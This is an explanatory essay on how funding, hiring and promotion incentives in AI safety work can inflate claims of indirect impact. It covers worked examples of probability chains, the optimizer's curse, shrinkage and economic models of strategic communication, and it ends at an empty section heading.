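# Grant, hiring and promotion incentives to inflate indirect impact in AI safety work

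## Indirect impact claims and the people who pay for AI safety work

AI safety work aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. People need funding to do it for a living, and funders usually want to know what good it will do. Suppose a researcher wants a year's salary to continue her interpretability research, which studies what the internal parts of a neural network compute. She likes the problem and is good at it, but the funder cares about catastrophes that AI might cause. She has to explain how understanding a small piece of a present-day model would make a future disaster less likely, and she may have little space to do so. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, planned to spend about $40 million on technical research. Its announcement, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, asked applicants to start with a 300-word expression of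 interest.

Nothing in this is dishonest, and starting from the problem seems to be common. *Impact stories for model internals* came out of a session at a 2023 workshop for AI researchers, many of whom were already excited about the area. The exercise was meant to help them think through what they were aiming for and why. It was inspired by *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), in which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda collected 19 arguments he had heard for why this kind of research reduces the risk of catastrophe. One of the 19 is the question of whether the field needs such an argument at all. Nanda later wrote that he still went back and forth on whether to think about these arguments day to day or just try to do good science, though he thought it useful to have several in mind so as not to depend on one fragile story. That is a reasonable defence,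 but it also means that a researcher in this area who needs a justification can usually find one.

How hard the justification is to check depends on which harms count. The simplest account counts a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including harm happening now. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that this account fits poorly with how many people in the field talk, since they tend to describe its goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. Most of the funders below are concerned with those future risks. Within a year or two, evidence can show whether a project reduced a medical system's error rate, but not whether it reduced the chance of a catastrophe in the 2030s.

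### Direct impact, indirect impact and theories of impact

Work has direct impact when the benefit comes from its own output, such as a training method that makes AI systems safer. It has indirect impact when the benefit comes through what other people later do, as when a student trained on the project makes a discovery or an official reads the paper and changes a rule.

One piece of work can have both direct and indirect impact. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) offers researchers a questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet", on how their work bears on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). It has separate boxes for "direct" effects and "diffuse" ones, a category somewhat wider than indirect impact as defined here. An example sheet covers a well-known paper on adversarial training, which means training a network on inputs deliberately altered to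 fool it. The sheet lists reduced vulnerabilities under direct effects, and its entries under diffuse effects include safety culture, with the note "field-building through creating a metric".

According to the same sheet, most real-world image classifiers do not use adversarial training because it reduces accuracy and takes more computing time. A safety method does nothing until somebody adopts it, so even the most direct claim of impact depends a little on other people's choices. Direct and indirect claims therefore differ only in degree, but a sceptic can at least run a method to see whether it works, and has no comparable test for a trained student or an informed official.

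A theory of impact is the stated chain of steps from a piece of work to its claimed benefit. Some funders treat constructing such a chain as a contribution in itself. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) counts work as research if it outlines technical problems and argues that solving them would reduce existential risk.

One entry on Nanda's list holds that interpretability will help regulators, because they could write better rules if they or the companies had tools for auditing AI systems. Spelled out for the researcher above, the chain runs roughly like this:

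1. Her method works on models far larger than the ones she studies.
2. Someone turns it into a tool that an auditor can use.
3. A legislature or regulator requires the audit.
4. The audit finds a dangerous model, and the company holds it back.
5. That model would otherwise have caused a catastrophe.

Suppose each of the five steps has a 70 per cent chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have. The whole chain then has about a 17 per cent chance of holding, compared with about 59 per cent if each step has a 90 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, and even 17 per cent is very generous for one person's year of work. But it is hard to see how a reviewer could tell whether any of these steps has a 70 or a 90 per cent chance, and using one figure instead of the other throughout changes the result by a factor of three and a half.

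Researchers may already discount indirect impact claims. A small discussion group rated Nanda's 19 arguments and ranked those that depend on industry norms, cultural change in the field, regulation and cooperation between developers in the bottom half, with regulation second from last and cooperation last. However, Nanda warned readers not to take the ratings seriously, and the group had no money to give out. The top-rated benefit, speeding up the work of other alignment researchers, was also somewhat indirect. The ratings are therefore only a hint of discounting, and they come from people who know the subject well.

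### Policy, field-building and influence from inside

Three indirect rationales come up again and again. Each of them can be true.

The policy rationale is that the work will change what governments require or what companies agree to do. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, invites proposals for government policies developed in enough detail for policymakers to debate, and for practices that AI companies could adopt voluntarily or be required to adopt. An honest example is Cybench, a set of tests for cybersecurity risks in AI models, which Percy Liang at Stanford University created with the funder's support. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Cybench has become a key part of the evaluations done before models are released, and national AI safety institutes have adopted it. The post is an appeal to donors, so its examples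 will be flattering, but outsiders can check whether an institute uses a test. A test score makes a model safer only if somebody acts on it. It is much harder to check whether any company held back or repaired a model because of the result, and the post does not claim that any did.

Field-building, which includes training, is work meant to increase the number, skill or coordination of people working on AI safety. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, and Coefficient Giving repeats the figure in the same post. If even a modest share of those people would otherwise have done something else, the programme has a good case for claiming impact.

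The strongest statement of the field-building view comes from *AI Governance* (2020) by Allan Dafoe, the founder of GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. Under what he calls the "product model", research is valuable for its written answers to specific questions, and he gives vaccine research as an example that fits well. Under the "field building model", most of the value comes from the competence, standing and connections that researchers gain and the juniors they train and place. Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of governance research comes from these things. Because he founded a centre that does this research, he has experience of the work and a stake in how it is valued.

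Dafoe also thinks researchers help to keep the product model alive, because they have "grant incentives to tell a compelling, concrete, narrative" about their intended research. On this account, the pressure inflates claims of direct impact rather than those of indirect impact. An applicant whose project is valuable mainly for what she will learn has reason to pretend that her paper will settle something. Dafoe adds that judging people on their research products may still be the best way to get the other benefits, much as governments award science grants on merit while justifying the budget by the skills and industries that follow. If he is right, a funder can believe in indirect impact without asking applicants to argue for it.

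The third rationale, influence from inside, is that a safety-minded employee improves an AI company's decisions by being there. Dafoe's essay contains the premises. Somebody, perhaps a chief executive or a general, will eventually make the decisions that matter; good decisions need competent advisers; and those advisers need trusted access to the people with power "in the room". His own career could serve as an example, since GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* page lists him as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind. Someone in that position can plausibly claim to affect decisions that an outside critic would hear about only afterwards. But in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking writes that many people, especially staff at frontier AI companies (those developing the most capable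 models), could have more impact by starting their own projects. The same post launches a scheme to recruit founders, so this advice suits Coefficient Giving's interests, just as advice to stay would suit the company's.

### Who decides

Claims of indirect impact can help people get grants, jobs and promotions. A grant funds work that hasn't happened yet, so the funder has little to judge except the applicant's record and theory of impact. An employer has to predict what a candidate will do, and the candidate may be just as unsure how much they can change from inside the organization. Promotions should be easier to decide because the work is already done, but a manager still has to judge how much of a good outcome to credit to the employee who claims it.

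Philanthropists make most of the grants relevant to this subject. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) calls Coefficient Giving the biggest funder in the field by far and expects it to give about $1 billion in 2026. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its grantmakers, the staff who investigate and recommend grants, usually find grantees through their own research rather than through applications, so much of the persuasion presumably happens in conversation. When they do publish a call for applications, they steer applicants towards particular topics. The 2025 technical call prioritised 21 research areas, and Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* acknowledges that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and did not rank what mattered most. This gives applicants working on unlisted problems an incentive to make them sound like listed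 ones.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, part-time recommenders advise on grants that Jaan Tallinn pays for, and Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the usual place for individuals to ask for small grants, closed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), which announced its successor. The successor's page, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, lists training and field-building in one entry and projects that "directly contribute" to reducing catastrophic risk in another.

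Most of the hiring and promoting happens elsewhere, and one paper's author list gives a fair idea of where. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from independent groups such as Apollo Research and FAR AI, and from universities including MIT and Harvard. These employers draw on the same pool of people. For example, a footnote marks work done before a move to Anthropic.

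Government institutes are also employers. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test AI models, and both are involved in funding research. Manifund describes the British institute's Alignment Project as a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and philanthropies. In the United States, CAISI works with two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, on a programme that pays for university-led research. Universities apply their own standards when they hire and promote, and Dafoe's remark that research products weigh heavily in careers fits them best.

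### Why feedback is weak

Employers and funders in AI safety rarely find out when they have fallen for an exaggerated claim. In most other fields they find out when the product fails or the patients do not recover, and they are more skeptical the next time they hear the same pitch.

The catastrophe these funders most want to prevent is rare and has not happened, so another year without one is almost no evidence of whether a particular grant helped. The outcome is also distant. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* describes the future its readers hope to influence as "far away and uncertain", and argues that people can still improve it, as they do when they save for retirement. That seems right, but funders can't check their progress the way savers can check an account balance.

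Shared credit also makes indirect impact hard to estimate. Dafoe gives a case in which the whole history is known. In 1913, H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard anticipate the need for global control. When governments attempted international control in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, Soviet–American bargaining, and the abilities and quirks of individuals. The most serious plan needed Robert Oppenheimer's technical brilliance. General Groves nearly stopped it, and Bernard Baruch presented it to the world in a distorted form. Historians with full archives could not quantify how much of that plan to credit to a novelist three decades earlier, and a grantmaker has to estimate the same sort of quantity in advance.

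The announcement of the Transformative AI Fund says to expect most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. This is a sensible way to fund speculative, early-stage projects, but it also makes a bad grantmaker hard to tell from an unlucky one. Suppose a good grantmaker finds one great success in every 20 grants on average, and a poor one finds one in every 40. After 40 grants, the good one still has about a 13 per cent chance of having found none, and the poor one about 36 per cent. An empty record is therefore only weak evidence against a grantmaker, even assuming that everyone can recognise a great success when it comes.

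Funders do get some feedback. They can see whether a trainee finished the course and found a job in the field, or whether an institute took up a benchmark, and the Transformative AI Fund promises quarterly reports on what it funds and why. These observations cover the early part of a theory of impact, while nearly all of the claimed value comes at the end. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page tells donors that impact in this area is hard to measure. Grantmakers may also be badly placed to judge what they can't measure. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing head argued that full-time grantmakers spend relatively little time in contact with the reality of technical work or of building organisations. The fund had responded by relying largely on people who spent most of their week doing such work and only a minority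 of it on grants.

People who give grants, jobs and promotions therefore depend on claims they mostly cannot check. This becomes a problem when the more persuasive claim is not the more accurate one. Suppose two researchers propose the same interpretability project, one using the 17 per cent chain and the other the 59 per cent chain, both in good faith. Grantmakers reward persuasion if they fund the second researcher more often, but not if they see through the difference. The question for grants is which of these happens and how often, and hiring and promotion raise their own versions of it.

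## What makes an impact claim inflated

An impact claim is inflated if it presents the impact as larger or more certain than the claimant's evidence supported when she made the claim. Whether she believed it and whether it came true are separate questions. Of the two interpretability researchers, the one who puts her chain at 59 per cent has inflated her claim if her evidence supports only 17 per cent, even if she believes every number in it. But if her method already works on large models and an auditor has asked to use it, 59 per cent may be fair, and her colleague may be underselling the project.

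### Lies, overconfidence, long shots and selling points

Inflating a claim is different from lying. A lie requires the speaker to believe that what she says is false, but people can believe their own inflated claims. A person can also lie without inflating anything. For example, an applicant who says she moved to Berkeley for the research, when she moved for the weather, has lied about her motive but claimed nothing about her impact.

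Sincere overconfidence is harder to separate from inflation because it so easily leads people to inflate their claims. But overconfidence concerns what a person believes and inflation concerns what she tells others, so either can occur without the other.

Incentives can inflate what an applicant believes as well as what she writes. Schwardmann and van der Weele, in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave people a demanding mental task and then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. When asked privately, that half were more confident in their own performance than the control group. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect. Their participants also looked for information in ways that brought them more flattering feedback, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive. An applicant who knows she will have to pitch her project may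 therefore have convinced herself of its impact before she starts writing. This presumably happens more easily with a theory of impact, which, unlike the laboratory tasks, has no correct score.

An openly stated long shot, such as "there is perhaps a one in 200 chance that this works, but it would matter enormously", is not inflated if the evidence supports both the probability and the benefit. The benefit deserves as much attention as the probability, since a low probability can make a reader less suspicious of an exaggerated benefit.

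An applicant can choose a true claim to please a funder without inflating it. Suppose a project will mostly teach her statistics but might slightly help a regulator, and the funder cares about regulation. She can write only about the help to the regulator, provided she says it would be slight. If she lets the reader think it is the main benefit, she has overstated its size, even if every sentence is true. Doing this to attract money is also impact washing, but a claim can be inflated without that motive.

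### When a bet fails

A project's failure does not show that claims about its impact were inflated. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed the outcomes of 23 grants after at least two years. He rated 11 as successful as expected or more so and six as less successful, and found too little information to judge the other six. The ratings are rough because he relied mostly on brief web searches and some grantees' work was unpublished or hard to find. He kept most of the individual assessments private, partly because he thought most grantees had taken risky bets with a high expected value and public criticism would hurt them.

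A grant's success doesn't show that the claims made for it were accurate either. One of the grants gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but added that its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some broader change, which was still uncertain. These figures would support an applicant's claim that the grant would bring a larger audience, but would be very little evidence for a claim that it would produce new researchers.

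A project's failure is stronger evidence against a claim when the claimed chance of success was high. Suppose an applicant claims a 90 per cent chance of success when her evidence supports 50 per cent. Failure is five times as likely at 50 per cent as at 90 per cent, so even one failure is a reason for some suspicion. Now suppose she claims 5 per cent when her evidence supports 1 per cent. She has inflated her chances fivefold, but the project would fail 95 per cent of the time at her figure and 99 per cent of the time at the lower one, so the funder learns almost nothing from its failure. The 5 per cent figure would begin to look doubtful only after about 60 such failures in a row. Many claims of indirect impact are more like the 5 per cent claim than the 90 per cent one, at least when people put honest numbers on them.

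### How small overstatements multiply

An upskilling grant, for example, pays a person to study or practise so that she can do AI safety work later. The numbers below are again invented, and each step assumes the earlier ones.

| Step | Cautious | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| The grantee stays in the field | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| She would not have done so without the grant | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| She joins a team that matters | 0.3 | 0.5 |
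| She changes a company's practice | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| All four steps | 0.0045 | 0.035 |

The hopeful result is nearly eight times the cautious one, though no step has more than doubled and none looks absurd. The difference could easily decide whether the grant is funded. For a $50,000 grant, the funder pays about $11 million per changed practice on the cautious figures and about $1.4 million on the hopeful ones. A funder willing to pay $5 million for such a change should approve the grant only on the hopeful figures.

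There is some evidence for the top row. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay reviewed more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that around 80 per cent of alumni were still working in AI safety, a result he called preliminary. These people had already got into fellowships that could lead straight to a job, so the figure for beginners may well be lower, but the data give 0.7 some support. For the row below, Clay was still looking for collaborators to help analyse counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the fellowship. The best data therefore cover the step on which the two columns disagree least.

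Applicants can also inflate the result by leaving out a step, which has the same effect as giving it a probability of 1. Without the counterfactual step, the cautious product rises from 0.0045 to 0.015. Both columns omit whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, a step raised by Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who audited 17 training and career programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*. If there is an even chance that it would have, both products fall by half. Even with every step included, several organisations can each claim full credit for the same change.

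Multiplying probabilities along a long chain has a deservedly bad reputation. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* recounts that Silver divided the route into six stages and gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump about 75 per cent.

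Eliezer Yudkowsky's main point in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* is that each stage's probability has to assume that all the earlier stages succeeded. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. Likewise, a grantee who has stayed in the field and joined a good team is probably more capable than the average applicant, so 0.1 may be too low for the last step. Yudkowsky also argues that people's guesses drift towards the middle of the scale, so anyone can push the overall probability towards zero by adding stages. He recommends not using the method at all.

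That seems too strong. The multiplication is correct if the probabilities are conditional and every step is necessary. The second condition is more doubtful here, because a grantee who has no contact with a company may still write a useful paper. The 0.0045 is the chance of impact by one route, but the value of the grant depends on all of them. Adding routes can also lead to an overestimate, a problem that *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses. Ten independent routes with a 2 per cent chance each give about an 18 per cent chance that at least one works. If the true chance for each is 0.5 per cent, the total is about 5 per cent.

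So the table can't show which column is inflated. A sceptic can reject almost any grant by putting 0.3 in every column, and an enthusiast can justify the same grant by putting 0.5. Claiming that either is wrong requires evidence about at least one of the steps.

### Mixed motives

The interpretability researcher likes her problem and worked out its theory of impact afterwards. That order doesn't affect whether her method will work on a larger model, but it may have affected how hard she looked for reasons why it wouldn't, so a reviewer has grounds to look harder. Her interest also matters to the funder, because if she would have done the work unpaid, the grant has less counterfactual impact, however useful the work is. Thomas-Walters notes that 30 per cent of alumni of MATS, the mentoring programme, said they would have taken part without any stipend.

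An engineer might join a frontier AI company for the salary and, while there, find a flaw in a safety test and get it fixed. She would be wrong about her motive if she said she took the job to make AI safer, but she could truthfully say that the test is better because of her. If she told a promotion committee that she had averted a disaster, she would probably be inflating her claim, and so would a colleague who had taken a pay cut to work on AI safety and said the same.

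A rationale can also come from the funder. Suppose a grantmaker reads a proposal for a dataset and remarks that regulators could use it, so the applicant adds a paragraph about regulators. If the grantmaker knows what regulators need, her remark is evidence the applicant can fairly rely on. But if she only said that her colleagues like to see something about regulation, the applicant has learned only what the funder likes. Either way, the grantmaker should not later treat the paragraph as independent support for her own idea.

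In all of these cases, the person had another reason for making the claim. Mixed motives justify checking a claim, but they do not show that it is false.

### What would count as evidence of inflation

Funders can seldom find out exactly what an applicant knew, so they would mostly have to detect inflation from patterns across many claims. Informative patterns would include forecasts that systematically exceed outcomes, claims that change with the audience, and private estimates lower than public ones.

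The closest thing to a test of forecasts comes from Open Philanthropy, whose grantmakers often attach probabilities to what a grant will achieve, such as a 70 per cent chance that the grantee will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) compared 743 of these predictions with what happened and found them reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events given a certain probability happened about that often. Predictions made with more than 90 per cent confidence were an exception, coming true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. This is modest evidence against general inflation by grantmakers. The predictions covered all the causes that Open Philanthropy funded, mostly over a few years, and the person who made a prediction usually scored it too. The comparison also left out applicants' own claims.

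A similar test of applicants would have to allow for the winner's curse. Funders pick the proposals with the highest estimates, and those tend to disappoint even when everyone is honest, so a shortfall among funded projects would not be enough to show inflation. The test would also have to separate a project's success from the difference the money made. In the summer of 2026, FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, ran the tool on 18 AI safety proposals. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by an employee of the company, describes one project that supports journalism. The tool gave a 78 per cent chance that official government proceedings would cite the journalism at least twice by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, and an 81 per cent chance if the donor met the full request. On those figures, an applicant who promised an 81 per cent chance of success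 would be right, but she would be badly wrong to credit all of it to the donation, which adds only three percentage points.

These are machine forecasts, and nobody can compare them with outcomes until 2029. Even then, documented use may be a poor measure of impact. The rationales in FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* repeatedly mention that governments and AI companies rarely credit outside work by name, including tools they may already be using privately. An honest claim could therefore look inflated simply because the work's users didn't credit it.

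There is a little evidence on whether claims change with the audience. In Thomas-Walters's audit, several programmes gave different figures for the same thing in different places, such as blog posts and job advertisements. She attributed this to organisations updating their numbers, and did not report whether funders were given the higher figures. She also found that some of the highest figures appeared only in promotional material. LASR Labs stated in recruitment posts that 90 per cent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, and Talos gave a figure of 70 per cent in a donation appeal. Neither had published an impact report, while programmes that did publish them gave lower figures. But these are different organisations, and some may simply place more of their people. A better test would compare what one organisation told donors, applicants and its own board in the same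 month.

The clearest evidence that people privately expect less impact than they publicly claim comes from outside AI safety. Chubb and Watermeyer's *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (2017) draws on the views of 50 academics in Britain and Australia about the impact statements in their grant applications. In The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, a British professor says of one such claim, "Would I believe it? No. Would it help me get the money? Yes." According to Times Higher Education, some of the academics thought predicting future impact was impossible, so they had no private estimate to compare with a public one. A confident prediction from one of them would still be inflated, because it would have no evidence behind it.

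No comparable study of AI safety applicants seems to exist. Funders have some private estimates. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Thomas-Walters, wrote that Coefficient Giving had investigated his programme's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Those results would show what a funder believed, but a study of inflation would also need to know what the applicants believed. Even a confidential survey of applicants would miss some inflation. If people who expect to persuade others first persuade themselves, as in the experiments, their private estimates will be as inflated as their public ones.

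## How choosing among uncertain proposals rewards inflation

A funder can end up paying mostly for overestimated work even if every applicant is honest. This can happen when some proposals are harder to judge than others, and the funder takes all the estimates at face value and funds the proposals that look best.

### When everyone is honest

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder receives equal numbers of direct and indirect proposals, and that the true values of both kinds follow the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The average is 0, which represents an ordinary proposal, and the standard deviation is 1, so about two-thirds of the values lie between −1 and 1. The funder sees only estimates of these values. The estimates are right on average, but their errors, also normally distributed, have a standard deviation of 0.5 for direct proposals and 2 for indirect ones, because a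 reviewer can test a method but can't test how a future official will act.

The funder pays for the tenth of proposals with the highest estimates, which puts the cutoff at about 2.1. About 17 per cent of the indirect proposals exceed it but only 3 per cent of the direct ones, so about 86 per cent of the funded proposals are indirect. This happens because estimates for indirect proposals have a standard deviation of about 2.2 (the square root of 1² + 2²), against about 1.1 for direct proposals, so more of them are far above the average. Just as many are far below it, but the funder rejects those proposals and never learns how wrong the estimates were. An indirect proposal of exactly average value has a 14 per cent chance of a grant, compared with about one in 90,000 for an equally average direct proposal.

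The funded indirect proposals have an average estimated value of about 3.3 and an average true value of about 0.7, compared with about 2.6 and 2.0 for the funded direct proposals. Most of the funded proposals therefore come from the weaker group, which the funder believes is the stronger one.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this kind of disappointment follows from choosing the highest of several unbiased estimates. With three equally good options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With 30 options, the shortfall is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Real differences between the options reduce the shortfall, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. When the true values of three options lie one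 standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best one 73 per cent of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The original article gave this figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

The older name, the winner's curse, comes from auctions and competitive bidding, where the winner is often whoever most overestimated the value or underestimated the cost. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), agrees that the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse have a similar mathematical structure. He also stresses that someone subject to the curse may still be choosing well. If every estimate is equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, and the only mistake is to take that estimate at face value. The funder above makes a worse mistake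 because its estimates are not equally noisy.

Roads and railways show the same pattern, tending to cost more and deliver less than their planners predicted, and researchers have long disputed why. Bent Flyvbjerg and his associates attributed this to deliberate misrepresentation by project developers. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) replied in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that selection can produce the whole pattern even when the original predictions are unbiased. This doesn't rule out misrepresentation, since both can happen together. Disappointing grants could likewise result from selection, misrepresentation or both.

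### Discounting noisy estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what the funder would have expected beforehand. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the example the funder expects 0 beforehand, so it only has to multiply each estimate by a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of errors ÷ standard deviation of true values)²)

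The weight is 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8 for direct proposals and 1 / (1 + 2²) = 0.2 for indirect ones, so an indirect proposal needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally with a direct one. If the funder ranks the proposals by these shrunken estimates and again funds the top tenth, the two groups' shares of the funded proposals are exactly reversed.

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of grants, estimates at face value | 14% | 86% |
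| Average true value of those grants | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Share of grants after shrinkage | 86% | 14% |
| Average true value of those grants | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Direct grants look worse after shrinkage only because the funder now makes six times as many of them. Across the whole list, shrinkage raises the average true value from 0.86 to 1.28. Perfect knowledge would have given about 1.75. Refusing all indirect proposals would have given 1.25, which in this example is only slightly worse than shrinkage.

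In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated choosing one charity out of 30, with the same ratios of error to true value. The face-value method picked a charity from the noisier group 93 per cent of the time, while shrinkage picked one from the better-measured group 90 per cent of the time.

All of this assumes that direct and indirect work vary equally in true value, which many people in AI safety would reject. They could say that most training programmes achieve little and a few transform the field. As titotal points out, the weight depends on how spread out the true values are relative to the errors, not on the errors alone. If the true values of indirect proposals were also four times as spread out as those of direct ones, both kinds would get a weight of 0.8, and the indirect proposals that filled the list would deserve to be there. The curse is also weaker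 when true values include rare, enormous successes, and worse when the estimates include rare, enormous errors. A funder who believes in such successes has good reason to discount indirect claims less, but needs evidence for that belief beyond the claims themselves.

That evidence is hard to get because a funder sees only the combined spread of values and errors. Companies that run thousands of product experiments can get it more easily. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its method reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and in evaluations at Meta. Philanthropists have no such supply of results, and titotal worries that a badly chosen correction could do more harm than the winner's curse.

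In the example, though, even a poor correction helps. If the funder assumes an error of 1 for indirect proposals, half the true figure, it gives them a weight of 0.5. Indirect proposals still receive about 62 per cent of the grants, but the average true value of the funded proposals rises to about 1.09, achieving a little over half of the possible improvement.

Some funders already discount their estimates. The charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence for higher incomes rests almost entirely on follow-ups to one experiment. According to titotal, GiveWell does not separately correct for having picked the highest estimates, partly because it thinks its scrutiny already reduces the problem. titotal found barely any discussion of the curse by other groups in effective altruism. But at least some people who give money away know the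 idea. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* calls adverse selection "extremely important" and warns that liking a project more than one's peers do is evidence of having overrated it. Grantmakers who know about the curse but discount by instinct, rather than applying a set weight such as 0.2, may discount too little or too much.

### When applicants respond

So far, nobody has tried to influence the estimates. Now suppose an applicant with an exactly average indirect project adds 1 to her claim, and the funder's estimate rises by the same amount. If the funder takes estimates at face value, her chance of a grant doubles from 14 to 29 per cent. If it uses shrinkage, her chance rises from 1.7 to 5.2 per cent. Shrinkage cuts her gain from about 14 percentage points to 3.5, but she still does better by exaggerating.

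A sensible funder would expect this and believe her less. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a person can convey to a listener who knows she has an interest in the answer. In the model, now known as cheap talk, the speaker knows something the listener doesn't know and can't check, and she can say anything without penalty.

Suppose a project deserves somewhere between 0 and 100 weeks of work, every length is equally likely, and only the applicant knows the right one. The funder wants to pay for exactly that many weeks, but the applicant is fond of the project and would like 10 more. If the funder believed precise figures, every applicant would add 10, so the funder can't believe them. At most, the applicant can credibly say whether the project deserves less or more than 30 weeks. The funder then pays for the middle of that range, which is 15 weeks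 or 65. An applicant whose project deserves 25 weeks would like 35, so she truthfully reports the lower range because 15 is closer to 35 than 65 is.

If she wanted 25 extra weeks or more, her claims would carry no information. The same is true of an applicant who needs a salary and would take as many weeks as she could get. Crawford and Sobel found that, under some further assumptions, talk becomes more informative as the two parties' preferences get closer. This is mildly encouraging for AI safety, where many applicants want the same outcome as the funder, though they also need an income.

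Most applications are not pure cheap talk. Some models assume instead that people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the cases between these two, where people can lie but lose something by it. A theory of impact usually includes claims from across this whole range. An applicant would take a risk by inventing a published paper, a somewhat smaller one by overstating an auditor's interest in her method, and almost none by overstating what legislators will do in 2032, so she would probably exaggerate most about the legislators.

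Applicants also decide how to spend their time, and *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies how pay affects that decision. Its main example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. She has a reason to teach the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which nobody measures. Holmström and Milgrom show that rewarding one task becomes less desirable as the competing tasks become harder to measure. A fixed wage can be best even when a good measure of one task is available.

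In AI safety, a funder that rewards papers will get more papers and less mentoring, which hurts indirect impact and fits Dafoe's complaint about research products. But a funder that rewards persuasive theories of impact will get better-written theories from people who spend less time on research. Rewarding the number of trainees who find jobs in the field would favour programmes that admit people who would have found such jobs anyway.

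A fixed wage works in Holmström and Milgrom's model because they assume that people enjoy work up to a point. That assumption fits an interpretability researcher who likes her problem. Once she has a salary that doesn't depend on how she describes her work's impact, she has little reason to exaggerate it. But the funder still has to decide who gets the salary, and her description affects that decision.

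Holmström's model of career concerns, in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), explains why people might keep exaggerating even when it fools nobody. A manager's output is the sum of her talent, her effort and luck. Employers see only the total and pay for the talent they infer from it, so she works hard to look talented. They expect this effort and subtract it when judging her talent. She gains no advantage, but if she relaxed, they would still subtract the usual amount and underrate her. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some of the mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

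Holmström wrote about effort, but his reasoning also applies to exaggeration. If every indirect applicant adds 1 to her claim, a funder that knows this subtracts 1 from each claim and makes the same grants as before. Consider an applicant whose project has a true value of 2, which is better than about 98 per cent of the pool. Under shrinkage, she has about a 13 per cent chance of a grant if she adds the usual 1. If she is candid, the funder still subtracts 1, and her chance falls to about 5 per cent. She therefore has a strong reason to exaggerate, even if she knows that the grants would be the same if nobody did.

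Exaggeration is also worse than effort in one respect, because it produces nothing. Real applicants also exaggerate by different amounts. If those amounts vary with a standard deviation of 1 and the funder can't tell who added what, the variance of its errors rises from 4 to 5 and the correct weight falls from 0.2 to about 0.17. Honest applicants are then discounted more because others exaggerate. The pressure to exaggerate should be greatest for newcomers, because in Holmström's basic model each new piece of output changes employers' opinions most when they know least about a worker.

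### Claims, work and people

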